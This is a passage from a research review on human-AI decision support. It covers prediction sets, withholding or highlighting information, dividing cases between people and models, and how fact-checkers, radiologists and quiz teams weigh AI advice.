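| Names | 91.1% | 1.8 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

All these gains were statistically significant. On the emotion task, people were right 59.1% of the time with conformal sets and 55.4% with three-answer lists. Another 50 people did the same task with sets averaging 2.8 answers instead of 2.5, and they were right 56.9% of the time.

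The effect on speed was less consistent. People who saw conformal sets were clearly faster than both other groups on the name task. Speeds did not differ significantly on the other two tasks, though people without help were fastest on average on the emotion task. The time it takes to read a list can cancel out the time saved by having fewer answers to consider.

The trial is good evidence that a list should get shorter when the model is more certain. It is weaker evidence that people do better when shown less, because no group saw only the model's top answer and none saw its probabilities. On the emotion and name tasks, people with conformal sets were less accurate than the model's top answer, so they might have done better by copying it. The sets also helped most when they contained only one answer, so much of their value may have come from giving a single answer when the model was confident.

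In a later critique, *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out that people who know the stakes can use a calibrated probability to decide how to act, but a set does not show which of its answers is more likely, so there is no single best way to use it.

Take patient C, whose list contains psoriasis and ringworm. Suppose that half the clinic's patients have eczema, a third have psoriasis and a sixth have ringworm. Three doctors could reasonably use the same list in different ways:

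- One starts from how common each condition is, gives the list an 80% chance of being right, and arrives at 53% for psoriasis, 27% for ringworm and 20% for eczema.
- Another rules out eczema and treats the other two as equally likely.
- A cautious doctor chooses the treatment with the least bad outcome if it turns out to be wrong, and might treat ringworm because it spreads.

The model's probabilities would have shown that psoriasis and ringworm were about equally likely and that eczema was still possible. Because people may misuse probabilities too, Hullman and colleagues do not conclude that designers should abandon prediction sets. They recommend that experimenters work out which strategy people follow, rather than just search for the list length that gives the highest accuracy. A length that works for one strategy could fail when the task or the people change.

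### Giving no advice in some cases

The most extreme way to show people less is to give them no recommendation at all. In *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2024) argue that designers should choose recommendations for their effect on people's decisions, not only for their accuracy. In their framework, a recommendation changes a decision only when the person complies with it and would have decided differently without it.

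The earlier example of salaried and self-employed borrowers shows how withholding some recommendations can help. Before its update, the model was less accurate than the officer for self-employed applicants, and an officer who followed every recommendation would be right 70% of the time. If the model made recommendations only for salaried applicants, the same officer would be right 80% of the time. An officer who already knew when to ignore the model would not benefit from this change.

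McLaughlin and Spiess compared several recommendation algorithms in an online experiment that simulated hiring, and argue that their framework explains why some did better than others. They also derive algorithms that limit worst-case damage.

Dreyfuss and Hoong describe an earlier model by the same pair that gives another reason to show people less. In it, people face an extra penalty if they go against a recommendation and turn out to be wrong. For example, a doctor might be blamed more for missing a diagnosis that the computer had suggested. The doctor may then follow even doubtful recommendations, so a designer can improve decisions by withholding recommendations when the computer's prediction is uncertain.

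Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Should I stay or should I show?*, tried to learn from data when help is useful. For a case with features *x*, they define the value of information as

$$\mathrm{VoI}(x) = r_0(x) - r_1(x)$$

where *r*<sub>0</sub> is how often people are wrong without the model's help and *r*<sub>1</sub> is how often they are wrong with it. If people misjudge 40% of a certain kind of email alone and 15% with help, the value is 25 percentage points. If help raises their error rate from 20% to 30%, the value is minus 10 points. The best policy never shows help when the value is negative, and if there is a limit on how often it can show help, it starts with the cases where the value is highest.

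Giacchetta and colleagues first applied the policy to decisions from earlier experiments. On an email task, people spotted fraud more accurately without the model's answer (79%) than with it (76%). Showing the answer for at most 30% of emails raised estimated accuracy to about 81%. On a task with blurry pictures, prediction sets raised accuracy from 77% to 85%, and withholding them in some cases added only about one more point.

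On the email task, a simpler policy that offered help on the most uncertain cases never beat giving no help. The model's advice does not necessarily improve the decision in a difficult case.

The researchers then recruited 545 people to judge 20 emails or pictures each. Some people chose when to see the model's help, while the learned policy chose for others. The limit on help was either 6 or 14 of the 20 cases.

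| Task | Accuracy when people chose | Accuracy when the policy chose |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures | 77% | 80% |
| Emails | 83% | 82% |

On the pictures, people with the higher limit on help were right 83% of the time, compared with 74% for those with the lower limit. This was the only statistically significant difference. For that task, at least, people needed more help than the lower limit allowed. But no group saw help on every case, so this part of the study did not directly test whether people do better when shown less.

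On the emails, people followed 96% of the advice they had asked for but only 85% of the advice the policy gave them. Giacchetta and colleagues suggest that people may value help less when they did not request it, but people probably ask for help when they are unsure, which would make them more likely to follow it anyway. The policy chose useful moments to give advice, but people did not take full advantage of it. The policy group was right 82% of the time, and would have been right 85% of the time if everyone in it had accepted the model's answer whenever they saw it.

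### Showing selected facts

A model can also help without giving a prediction or recommendation. It could pick out a few facts from a long loan application and leave the officer to judge them. Guo and Spiess (2026) study this approach, which they call highlighting, in *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making*. Each fact is true and easy to check, and the officer can combine it with their own knowledge.

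But the choice of facts also carries information. Guo and Spiess compare a "sophisticated" reader, who knows how the program chooses facts and takes this into account, with a "naive" reader, who considers only the facts shown. They prove that a selection ideal for a sophisticated reader can be arbitrarily bad for a naive one.

Their proof uses an example like this one. An applicant may or may not have paid a late fee, and has either no debt or a debt of $10,000. All four combinations are equally common, and the program can show only one of the two facts. It shows the late-fee record if the applicant has exactly one of the two problems, and the debt otherwise.

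| Late fee | Debt | Fact shown |
|---|---|---|
| no | none | no debt |
| yes | none | a late fee |
| no | $10,000 | no late fee |
| yes | $10,000 | a debt of $10,000 |

A sophisticated officer can work out both facts every time. If the screen shows "no late fee", this officer knows that the applicant owes $10,000. A naive officer takes the same message as mildly good news and assumes an average debt of $5,000. The naive officer would do much better with a program that always showed the debt, which matters more than a late fee. The naive officer's mistake grows with the debt, so there is no limit to how misleading the clever selection can be.

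The same problem can arise when a model gives no advice. An officer who knows that the loan model withholds advice when it is likely to be wrong can treat the lack of advice as a reason to check the application more carefully. An officer who doesn't know this may think that the application has no problems. A fixed threshold is easier to explain, and Dreyfuss and Hoong's specialists could see which threshold applied.

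Guo and Spiess recommend choosing which facts to show as if readers were naive. This choice is easier to compute, and a sophisticated reader who understands it should do at least as well as a naive one. They tested the approach on 1,521 homes in the Minneapolis–St. Paul area. A simulated naive reader saw some facts about each home and estimated its value and its other features. The error score was 1 when the reader saw nothing.

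| Facts shown | Error score |
|---|---|
| The same 10 for every home | 0.39 |
| 10 chosen for each home | 0.16 |
| All 43 | 0.24 |
| As many as helped, usually about 25 | 0.13 |

The simulated reader did better with ten well-chosen facts than with all 43. According to Guo and Spiess, some facts added more noise than information to the estimate of the home's value. But the program chose facts by checking which ones brought the reader's estimate closer to the home's recorded value, so it could leave out facts that were misleading for that home. When someone applies for a loan, there is no repayment outcome to check against, so a loan model could not choose facts this way, and choosing them would probably have a smaller advantage over showing everything.

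## The view that cases should be divided between people and models

The changes described so far leave a person to combine the model's output with their own judgment. Some researchers think people do this badly however the output is displayed, which limits how much any display can help. These researchers would decide in advance whether a person or the model handles each case. For example, a bank could let its model decide the applications it is confident about and send the rest to an officer.

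In the earlier example of borrowers, letting the model decide the salaried cases and the officer decide the self-employed ones would give 80% accuracy, even if the officer did not know when to follow the model.

### What reviews of the experiments found

Much of the support for this view comes from *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) of 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In these experiments, people working with AI did worse on average than whichever of the two did better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). Teams gained when the people were better than the AI and lost when the AI was better.

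Changing what the AI showed people did not seem to help. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) notes that neither AI confidence nor explanations led to complementary performance in these studies. But results varied considerably around the average. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), the losses were in decision tasks, while teams gained when creating content, and the studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall effect.

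Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, a follow-up on generative AI, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) had AI agents find and read the studies, with small human checks. The agents extracted 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. Only 171 results came from experiments that also tested the AI alone, and in those, teams scored 0.35 standard deviations below the better of the person alone and the AI alone. This comparison is slightly unfair to teams, because whichever member scored higher in a small experiment probably had some luck.

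Teams did better when people and AI handled different parts of the task. This fits the case for dividing work, but it is only a correlation across experiments that differed in many other ways, and dividing a task is different from dividing cases. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* cites contrary evidence from Liu and colleagues' meta-analysis of 52 health-care studies, in which clinicians who considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment did better than teams that worked by sequential hand-off.

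### Predicting accuracy from the displayed figure

To divide cases well, a designer has to know how accurate people will be on each kind of case. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, developed a way to measure this and tested it on fact-checking. They define *V*(*x*) as the chance that a person decides correctly after seeing a calibrated assessment *x*, here the model's probability that a statement is true.

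They measured *V* in July 2024 with 1,501 US adults, who each checked 30 statements based on Wikipedia. About 65% of the statements were true. Participants saw a calibrated probability from GPT-4o, which was a leading OpenAI model at the time and had no web access. They could search the web themselves, earned 35 cents for each right answer, and learned the truth after each statement.

Because the assessment is calibrated, it also gives the model's own accuracy. At 24%, for example, answering "false" is right 76% of the time.

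| Displayed chance that the statement is true | People's accuracy, *V*(*x*) | Model's own accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 24% | 73% | 76% |
| 50% | 62% | 50% |
| 57% | 64% | 57% |
| 81% | 79% | 81% |

People did better than the model when its assessment was between 33% and 69%, and worse outside that range. Someone who combined the assessment with their own information correctly would never do worse than the model, because they could always copy it. So when *V* is below the model's accuracy, people misused what they saw.

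The measured curve was roughly convex, which means that a straight line between any two points on it never passes below the curve. This shape favours showing people the exact figure. Suppose half the statements have an assessment of 24% and half have 81%. People who see the exact figures are right 76% of the time, the average of 73% and 79%. If the designer gives both kinds of statement the same message, the most it can convey is their average chance of being true, 52.5%. At that figure, people are right only about 63% of the time. In general, if a share *w<sub>i</sub>* of the statements has assessment *x<sub>i</sub>*, convexity means that

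$$V\Big(\sum_i w_i x_i\Big) \le \sum_i w_i V(x_i)$$

The left side is people's accuracy when they see one merged message, and the right side is their accuracy when they see the exact figures.

If the designer can also automate decisions, the best accuracy for each case is the highest of three numbers:

$$W(x) = \max\{V(x),\; x,\; 1-x\}$$

These are the accuracies of a person who sees the figure, of always answering "true", and of always answering "false". Suppose there are 300 statements, 100 at each of three assessments.

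| Who decides | Right at 24% | Right at 50% | Right at 81% | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who see the figure | 73 | 62 | 79 | 71.3% |
| The model | 76 | 50 | 81 | 69.0% |
| People at 50%, the model otherwise | 76 | 62 | 81 | 73.0% |

The method assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability a message conveys, not on its wording. This is a large assumption in a debate about displays, because a better explanation or format might raise *V* itself.

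The curve may also not be convex in other tasks. If people stopped making an effort when they saw figures showing high confidence, hiding some of the detail could help. Agarwal and colleagues also calculated the best display for a designer who only wants people to agree with the model. For that goal, the curve is not convex, and the best display is a two-level signal like the one that worked for Dreyfuss and Hoong's loan specialists. Those specialists' own opinions added nothing to the model's score.

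### Five ways to divide the work

Agarwal and colleagues used the curve to predict the accuracy of five policies preregistered in *A Sufficient Statistic for Designing and Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2024). They then tested the policies on 2,000 new participants, each of whom checked eight statements under every policy.

| Policy | What people saw | Predicted accuracy | Actual accuracy |
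|---|---|---|---|
| Model decides confident cases | exact figure for the rest | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| Model decides confident cases | only that 57% of the rest are true | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| People decide everything | exact figure | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People decide everything | one of three levels: 24%, 57% or 81% | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| People decide everything | only that 65% of all statements are true | 67.3% | 68.9% |

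Every prediction was within 1.6 percentage points of the result. Together, the prediction errors were somewhat larger than chance would usually produce (p = 0.01), but the method correctly predicted which differences would matter. It probably underestimated how well people would do without the model because statements that were easy for the model were also slightly easier for people.

Letting the model decide the cases it was confident about raised accuracy by 2.6 points over always showing people the exact figure. People also helped, because the model alone would have been right 73.3% of the time, 1.6 points less than the best policy. But when the model decided its confident cases, showing people its assessment of the others added only 0.2 points, well within chance. *V* is nearly flat between 33% and 69%, so it makes little difference which figure in that range people see.

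The assessment was more useful when people had to decide every case themselves. It raised their accuracy by 3.5 points, and the three-level signal did as well as the exact figure.

Dividing the cases also saved time. People spent an average of 45 seconds per statement when they decided every statement with the exact figure shown. The average fell to 20 seconds when the model decided the cases it was confident about, and to 16 seconds when people saw no figures for the rest. These two lower averages count automated statements as taking no time.

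### Why people fell short of the model

People could have fallen short because they trusted the model too little or because they trusted themselves too much. Agarwal and colleagues separated these explanations with a formula that gives each source of information a weight:

$$\mathrm{logit}(p) = b\,\mathrm{logit}(x) + c\,\mathrm{logit}(s)$$

Here *p* is the person's final probability, *x* is the model's assessment, and *s* is the probability that the person's own information actually supports. If true and false statements are equally common and the two sources are independent, the correct weights are both 1. The estimated weights were 0.8 on the model's assessment and 1.6 on people's own information.

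Suppose the model gives a statement an 80% chance of being true, while a person's web search supports only 30%. Combining the two correctly gives 63%, so the person should answer "true". If they instead give the model a weight of 0.8 and their own search a weight of 1.6, they arrive at 44% and answer "false".

Participants' own answers showed the same overconfidence, as 29% of the statements they rated as certainly false were true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting people's overconfidence in their own information would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting their underuse of the model's assessment would add only 0.1. Using both perfectly would add 2.2 points. If that estimate is right, even a display that led people to combine the information perfectly would raise accuracy no more than automation did.

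Exaggerating the model's confidence might offset people's overconfidence in themselves. Agarwal and colleagues calculated the best exaggeration, assuming people respond to altered figures as they did to unaltered ones. It shows any assessment of 75% or more as 100%, and any assessment of 32% or less as 0%. The predicted accuracy is 74.7%, almost as high as for dividing the cases. But if people learn what the altered figures mean, predicted accuracy falls to 73.3%, slightly below the 73.5% predicted for unaltered figures, because the exaggeration hides the differences between confident cases.

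### What a better model changes

*V* describes people, so Agarwal and colleagues could combine it with another model's assessments without running a new experiment. They did this for GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading OpenAI model in mid-2026, which they gave web access.

| Projected result | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Model decides everything | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| People decide everything with the exact figure | 74.1% | 83.0% |
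| Best division of cases | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| Share of cases sent to people | 45.5% | 13.9% |

With GPT-4o, people who saw the model's assessments were slightly more accurate than the model. With GPT-5.6 Sol, leaving every decision to people would be more than three points less accurate than full automation. The best division would still give people about one case in seven, but this would add less than half a point of accuracy, down from 2.3 points with GPT-4o. Most of these cases would be near the edge of the range where people do better, so who decided them would make little difference to accuracy.

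The projection assumes that people would respond to a figure from GPT-5.6 Sol as they did to the same figure from GPT-4o. They might trust a stronger model more, or find its remaining doubtful cases harder. The test data also understate the new model's accuracy. Agarwal and colleagues checked 20 of its apparent errors and found that the official answer was wrong or ambiguous in 12.

### Radiologists who gained nothing from advice

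Most fact-checkers in this experiment were amateurs, but professionals can also fail to benefit from a good model. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 227 radiologists assessed chest X-rays, with or without a model's predictions and with or without the patient's clinical history. The model, CheXpert, dates from 2019 and used only the X-ray. The researchers measured accuracy by agreement with the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists, because many of the conditions have no definitive test.

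The model separated patients with and without a condition better than 78% of the radiologists did. Seeing its predictions moved the radiologists' estimates about 18% closer to the model's but did not make them more accurate on average. Seeing clinical history reduced the radiologists' average error by 4%.

Although the average effect was zero, predictions helped when the model was confident that a condition was absent and did harm when the model was uncertain. In the formula from the fact-checking study, the radiologists' weights were 0.26 for the model and 0.88 for their own information. This means they underweighted the model, while the fact-checkers mainly overweighted their own information. If the model gives a probability of 80% and their own information suggests 30%, the radiologists' weights produce an answer of about 40%, close to the fact-checkers' 44%. A designer who saw only the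 final answers would therefore have trouble telling whether people were underweighting the model or overweighting their own information.

Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists not only underweighted the model's prediction but also treated it as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray. The second mistake helps explain why advice did harm, since a radiologist who only moved too little in the right direction would still improve. Suppose 10% of patients have a condition, a radiologist suspects it, and the model gives a 30% chance. Taken alone, 30% is a reason for more suspicion, because it is three times the usual rate. But the model would normally give a higher figure for an X-ray that looks suspicious, so 30% should make the radiologist less suspicious. A radiologist who misses this will become more suspicious instead. The researchers estimated that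 in 22.5% of assessments, radiologists moved in the opposite direction from the one the advice warranted.

The best policy found rarely combined radiologists with the model. For airspace opacity, a cloudy area on the X-ray that may be fluid, pus or blood, it sent up to 51% of cases to a radiologist, depending on how heavily it weighted a missed diagnosis. In most of those cases, the radiologist would not see the model's prediction. This differs from the fact-checking result, where showing the figure for doubtful cases was harmless. If the radiologists had combined the information correctly, the best policy would have had many more of them work with the model's predictions, so training might change which policy is best.

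### Advice that makes people investigate less

People may also look for less information themselves after seeing advice. In the fact-checking experiment, participants spent about 40% less time on a statement when GPT-4o gave it a 100% chance of being true than when it gave it a 50% chance. But the accuracy of people's own information hardly changed across all statements, although it fell by 2.7 points for those the model rated as probably false.

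The effect varies between jobs. The radiologists took about 4% longer when they saw predictions. The fact-checking study cites a 2022 experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which more precise AI advice reduced recruiters' effort by nearly 40%. The recruiters were more accurate when the advice was less precise.

Even a perfectly rational person can make worse decisions after receiving advice that is usually right. Suppose a right decision is worth one point to a loan officer, who can find out whether a borrower will repay by making a phone call that takes 0.3 points of effort. If the borrower is equally likely to repay or default, the call raises the chance of a right decision from 50% to 100%, a gain of 0.5 points, so the officer makes it. If a model first gives advice that is right 75% of the time, the call adds only 0.25 points, so the officer skips it and accuracy falls from 100% to 75%.

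Chen, Lin and Huang (2026) prove in *Does AI Help or Harm?* that advice cannot lower average decision quality in this way when the world has only two possible states and the cost of investigating equals the uncertainty it is expected to remove. If the cost of the phone call fell in line with the remaining uncertainty, measured by entropy, it would be about 0.24 points after the advice, and the officer would still call. The guarantee is therefore most relevant to jobs where people can do a little checking at a small cost, and it doesn't cover a test that costs the same however much the doctor already knows.

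With three possible states, advice can do harm even under their assumption about costs. One of their examples has three kinds of patient: severe cases, low-risk cases who would benefit a little from treatment, and patients whom treatment would harm. Suppose a model identifies severe cases perfectly but can't tell the other two kinds apart.

| Patient | Share | Value of treatment | Treated without advice | Treated with advice |
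|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 10% | +3 | 86% | 100% |
| Low-risk | 30% | +1 | 44% | 0% |
| Harmed by treatment | 60% | −3 | 1% | 0% |

Without advice, the doctor investigates every patient, and the average benefit per patient is 0.36. With advice, the doctor treats the severe cases at once. For the other patients, the possible benefit is too small to justify the effort of investigating, so the doctor treats none of them. This saves the doctor effort, but the average benefit falls to 0.30. A hospital that judged the model only by its accuracy would miss this problem.

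### Replies from defenders of joint decisions

The law or public opinion may require a person to make some decisions. According to the radiology study, most AI tools approved by the US Food and Drug Administration for clinical decisions support doctors and do not act alone. Where automation is impossible, the fact-checking results support showing people the model's assessment, and the format seems to matter little. But keeping people in charge may reduce performance more as models improve. In the projections, the shortfall from the best division of cases grows from 1.6 points with GPT-4o to 3.7 with GPT-5.6 Sol.

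People may also have information that the model lacks, as the value of clinical history to the radiologists suggests. A rule based on the model's confidence sends them only the cases the model is unsure about. If a model confidently approves a loan to someone who has just lost their job, a loan officer who knows about the job loss will never see the application.

In the fact-checking experiment, leaving out people's answers on the model's confident cases reduced accuracy very little. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that a program combining each participant's answer with the model's assessment as well as possible would be right 75.3% of the time, compared with 74.9% for the best division of cases. But the participants knew little beyond what they could find in a web search. A bank could find out whether its officers know more by having them judge a random sample of the model's confident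 cases.

Another reply is that the experiments gave people too little chance to learn. Berger and colleagues re-examined the studies in the 2024 meta-analysis and found that only 10 of 74 gave participants the right answers during the task. When people received explanations without this feedback, teams did 0.31 standard deviations worse than their better member. When people received both, teams did 0.30 better, but the uncertainty around that estimate includes no gain. No study varied feedback within the same experiment, so other differences between the studies might explain the pattern. The fact-checkers learned the truth after every statement and still relied too much on their own information, but they saw only a probability, not an explanation they could learn to check.

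Dividing cases can also change how people decide the cases they receive. Suppose GPT-4o automatically accepts every statement it rates as more than 58% likely to be true and sends the rest to people without showing them its ratings. Participants who thought they were seeing the usual mix were right on 61.2% of the remaining statements. Agarwal and colleagues predict 65.3% for people who know that the likely truths have been removed, because they would be readier to answer "false". A designer who estimates people's accuracy from the old mix could therefore underestimate it and automate too much.

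### Choosing when to ask a person and what to show them

Designers can both divide cases and improve displays. In *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds*, Gao, Pang and colleagues (2026) treat the two as parts of one decision. For each case, their system chooses whether to involve a person, what to show them, and how to combine their answer with the model's. "Impressionable" means that people's answers depend on how the system presents its advice.

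The system minimises the expected error plus a penalty for asking a person. Suppose a hospital's model would be wrong on 12% of a certain kind of scan. With a doctor's help, the error rate would be 8% if the doctor saw a confident prediction and 5% if they saw a warning to check carefully. If the penalty for asking is 4 percentage points, the system should ask a doctor and show the warning, for a total of 9. If the doctors are busy and the penalty rises to 8, that total becomes 13, which is higher than the model's 12, so the model should decide alone.

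Older methods typically train a policy for one set of costs. Gao and colleagues instead train a model to predict the outcome of each possible choice, so a hospital can change the costs later without retraining. They tested the method on data from radiologists working with AI, on house-price predictions, and on a yes-or-no task with simulated people based on real behaviour. It did as well as or better than the policies they compared it with. A designer needs records of how people responded to each display under consideration, so a hospital that has shown its doctors only one kind of prediction would first have to collect records for the others.

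## When following the model more often improves decisions

Some of the changes described so far, such as exaggerated confidence, encourage people to follow the model more often, while others, such as counter-explanations, encourage them to follow it less. Which leads to better decisions depends on whether the person or the model is right when they disagree, and on whether the person can tell which is right.

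### The arithmetic of disagreement cases

On a task with two possible answers, such as whether a borrower will repay, exactly one of the two is right whenever the person and the model disagree. Let *m* be the share of disagreement cases in which the model is right, and *f* the share in which the person switches to its answer. If the person can't tell good advice from bad, they switch equally often in both kinds of case, and the share of disagreement cases they get right is

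$$f\,m + (1-f)(1-m)$$

The first term covers the cases where the person is right to switch to the model's answer, and the second covers those where they are right to keep their own. Each extra percentage point of switching changes the total by 2*m* − 1 points, so more switching helps only if the model is right in more than half of the disagreements.

| Model is right in | Correct answers if the person switches in 40% | In 60% | In 100% |
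|---|---|---|---|
| 60 of 100 disagreements | 48 | 52 | 60 |
| 40 of 100 disagreements | 52 | 48 | 40 |

A designer can work out which row applies without looking at the disagreement cases. When the person and the model give the same answer, they are right or wrong together, so any difference in their accuracy must come from the cases where they differ. For a uniform increase in switching, the change in joint accuracy over all cases is therefore

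$$\Delta J = \Delta f \times (\text{model's accuracy} - \text{unaided accuracy})$$

Suppose a loan model is right 70% of the time and an experienced officer 75% of the time, and they disagree on 25 of 100 applications. The model must be right in 10 of those 25 cases and the officer in 15. If a display led the officer to switch to the model's answer in 60% of disagreements instead of 40%, the officer would make one fewer correct decision per 100 applications, even though the model is usually right.

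With more than two options, the person and the model can both be wrong, so following the model more often can improve decisions even if the model is right in fewer than half of their disagreements, as long as it is right more often than the person. For example, if the model is right in 40 of 100 disagreements, the person in 25 and neither in 35, raising the share of disagreements in which the person switches to the model's answer from 40% to 60% increases correct answers from 31 to 34.

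### Following the right advice

People do much better if they can tell which advice to follow. Suppose again that the model is right in 60 of 100 disagreements. A person who switches to the model's answer in 80% of the cases where it is right, but in only 30% of the cases where it is wrong, gets 48 + 28 = 76 right. They switch 60 times in total, as often as the person in the table who gets 52 right. Someone who always follows the model gets 60 right.

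How often people follow a model is a poor indicator of their accuracy. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of a model that is right two thirds of the time and a person who follows it two thirds of the time. The person is always right if they override only the model's mistakes, but right only one third of the time if they override only its correct answers.

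*AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2023) applies this reasoning to the one-stage version of the experiment, in which people see the advice from the start. On a two-option task, joint accuracy equals the model's accuracy, plus the share of cases in which the person overrides a mistake, minus the share in which they override a correct answer. Two changes to a display can therefore raise accuracy by the same amount even if one increases reliance and the other reduces it. In this invented example, the model is right in 70 of 100 cases.

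| Display | Correct answers overridden | Mistakes overridden | Advice followed | Joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20 | 10 | 70% | 60% |
| First change | 10 | 10 | 80% | 70% |
| Second change | 20 | 20 | 60% | 70% |

The first change made people more willing to accept advice, and the second made them better at catching mistakes. An experimenter who measured only accuracy would see no difference between them, but the second would probably be more useful if the model later got worse.

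People can also beat the model without relying on it well. If they override 12 of the model's 30 mistakes and 8 of its 70 correct answers, they reach 74% accuracy, compared with the model's 70%, even though they accepted most of its mistakes. Someone who follows an accurate model every time may also perform well, but Raees and Papangelis call this compliance, not appropriate reliance.

Some designs mainly change how often people follow advice. In *Beyond Recommender* (2024), an AI that played devil's advocate reduced over-reliance but increased under-reliance, while one that gave direct recommendations did the reverse. A third AI, which analysed the case without directly recommending an answer, reduced both errors when its performance was low. The trust-adaptive explanations described earlier reduced the two errors combined, which suggests they helped people choose when to follow advice.

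If people already judge well when to follow the model, encouraging them to follow it more can lower their accuracy, even when the model is more accurate than they are. The person who got 76 of 100 disagreements right kept their own answer in 40 of them, and the model was right in only 12 of those 40. If a more forceful display made them switch to the model's answer in half of the 40, they would gain 6 right answers and lose 14, and their score would fall to 68.

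The relevant comparison is therefore between the model and the person *with* advice. Suppose joint accuracy is *J* with the current display, and a new one makes people give way in a share *q* of their remaining disagreements, whoever is right. Then

$$\Delta J = q \times (\text{model's accuracy} - J)$$

Pushing people to follow the model more often improves their decisions if they still do worse than the model after seeing its advice, and worsens their decisions if they already do better.

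### Why overstated confidence helped in one set of experiments and did harm in another

This rule helps explain why exaggerated confidence improved decisions in Vodrahalli and colleagues' experiments but reduced the benefit of advice in the 2024 experiments with city photographs. The table compares the model's accuracy with people's accuracy before and after they saw advice with unexaggerated confidence.

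| Task | Model minus unaided accuracy | Model minus joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Paintings (Vodrahalli) | +26 points | +15 points |
| Cities (Vodrahalli) | +17 points | +10 points |
| Incomes (Vodrahalli) | +8 points | +5 points |
| Sarcasm (Vodrahalli) | +5 points | +2 points |
| Cities (2024 experiments) | +5 points | −7 points |

The 2024 participants had little to gain from following the model more, because it was only five points better than unaided people (middle column). A uniform push towards such a model should still help slightly, but they did worse because the calibrated display had already made them more accurate than the model. With that display, they were right about 77% of the time and the model 70% (last column), so in the disagreements that remained, they were right more often than the model. Vodrahalli's participants were still less accurate than the model on every task.

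The rule explains the direction of the effect better than its size. In the 2024 experiments, overstated confidence lowered joint accuracy from about 77% to 72%. If it did so by making people equally more likely to accept the model's answer whenever they disagreed with it, they would have had to switch in about two thirds of their remaining disagreements. That seems like a lot when the displayed confidence was only ten points too high.

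One possible reason is that the displayed figures ranged from about 65% to 95%, while people alone were right about 65% of the time. Someone who compared the two would almost always have followed the model. The calibrated figures ranged from 55% to 85%, so the same person would sometimes have kept their own answer. This is conjecture, because people's confidence in their own answers presumably varied between photographs.

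The evidence that the model's advantage matters is stronger, but still indirect. Vodrahalli and colleagues found larger gains on the tasks with the most accurate advice. They also used their model of human behaviour to simulate the same altered display with advice of varying accuracy. The predicted gain in accuracy was 0.7 points when the advice was right 75% of the time, 1.9 points at 79%, and 3.1 points at 85%. A straight line through these figures puts the gain at zero when the advice is right about 72% of the time, close to the 69% accuracy that people averaged without advice. However, these predictions are for simulated people, and neither team varied only the accuracy of the advice in an experiment with real participants.

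The experiments differed in other ways too:

- **The number of options.** Vodrahalli's tasks had two possible answers, while the 2024 task had three. A third option doesn't change the rule, but it may change how people read the numbers. With two options, the model's preferred answer always has at least a 50% chance. With three, it can have 45%, which may look like a reason to reject it. Neither team tested this.
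- **The size of the change.** The 2024 experiments raised average confidence by ten points. Vodrahalli's fitted display made even very doubtful advice look fairly certain. If larger exaggerations were simply more harmful, that display should have done worse, so size alone can't explain the difference.
- **Feedback.** Neither Vodrahalli's participants nor those in the first 2024 experiment learned which answers were right, and overstated confidence did about the same harm in the second 2024 experiment, which gave some feedback. Feedback is therefore an unlikely explanation, although neither team tested continuous feedback.

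Vodrahalli and colleagues' UK results also show that it matters which advice people act on. The altered display made people adjust their answers more often, by 10 percentage points on the paintings and 17 on the cities, but accuracy rose much more on the paintings. An adjustment could be a small change in confidence that left the chosen answer the same, so these figures don't directly measure how often people switched answers.

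Nizri and colleagues' experiments can't settle the dispute, because they measured how closely people's ratings tracked the displayed figures, not how often their decisions were right.

### Expert quiz teams with AI teammates

The experiments on overstated confidence used amateurs and a single source of advice. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, studied 23 experienced quiz players in 24 competitive matches. The players formed nine teams, and each team chose two AI teammates from a pool of 16. Participants in an earlier open competition had built these AI agents on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which newer models have since surpassed. The question writers tried to exploit known weaknesses of both people and AI.

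On the bonus questions, a team first agreed on an answer without help. It then saw each agent's answer, confidence and explanation, and gave a final answer.

| Who answered | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Team before seeing advice | 42.8% |
| One of its two agents, picked at random | 59.4% |
| The better agent on each question, picked with hindsight | 77.6% |
| Team after seeing advice | 81.7% |

The agents were almost 17 points more accurate than the unaided teams, but with advice, the teams did 22 points better than a randomly chosen agent. They would probably have done worse if they had simply deferred to one agent more often. Some of the teams' advantage came from having two agents to choose between, and some from a second chance to discuss the question. In 5.5% of cases where nobody had been right at first, the team still reached the right answer.

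When a team was wrong and an agent had the right answer, the team failed to adopt that answer 3.9% of the time. Teams that were right at first switched to a wrong answer 1.7% of the time. The 3.9% rate is low partly because teams often had no firm opinion to give up. Among teams that were confident in their wrong answer, the rate was 16.9%.

Teams were much more likely to resist correct advice when one of their agents agreed with them. When one agent supported the team's wrong answer and the other gave the right one, the team failed to adopt the right answer in 64.5% of cases. There were only 31 such cases, but they accounted for about half of all the correct advice that teams missed. Teams also gave up a right answer in 12.9% of the 62 cases where their agents contradicted it.

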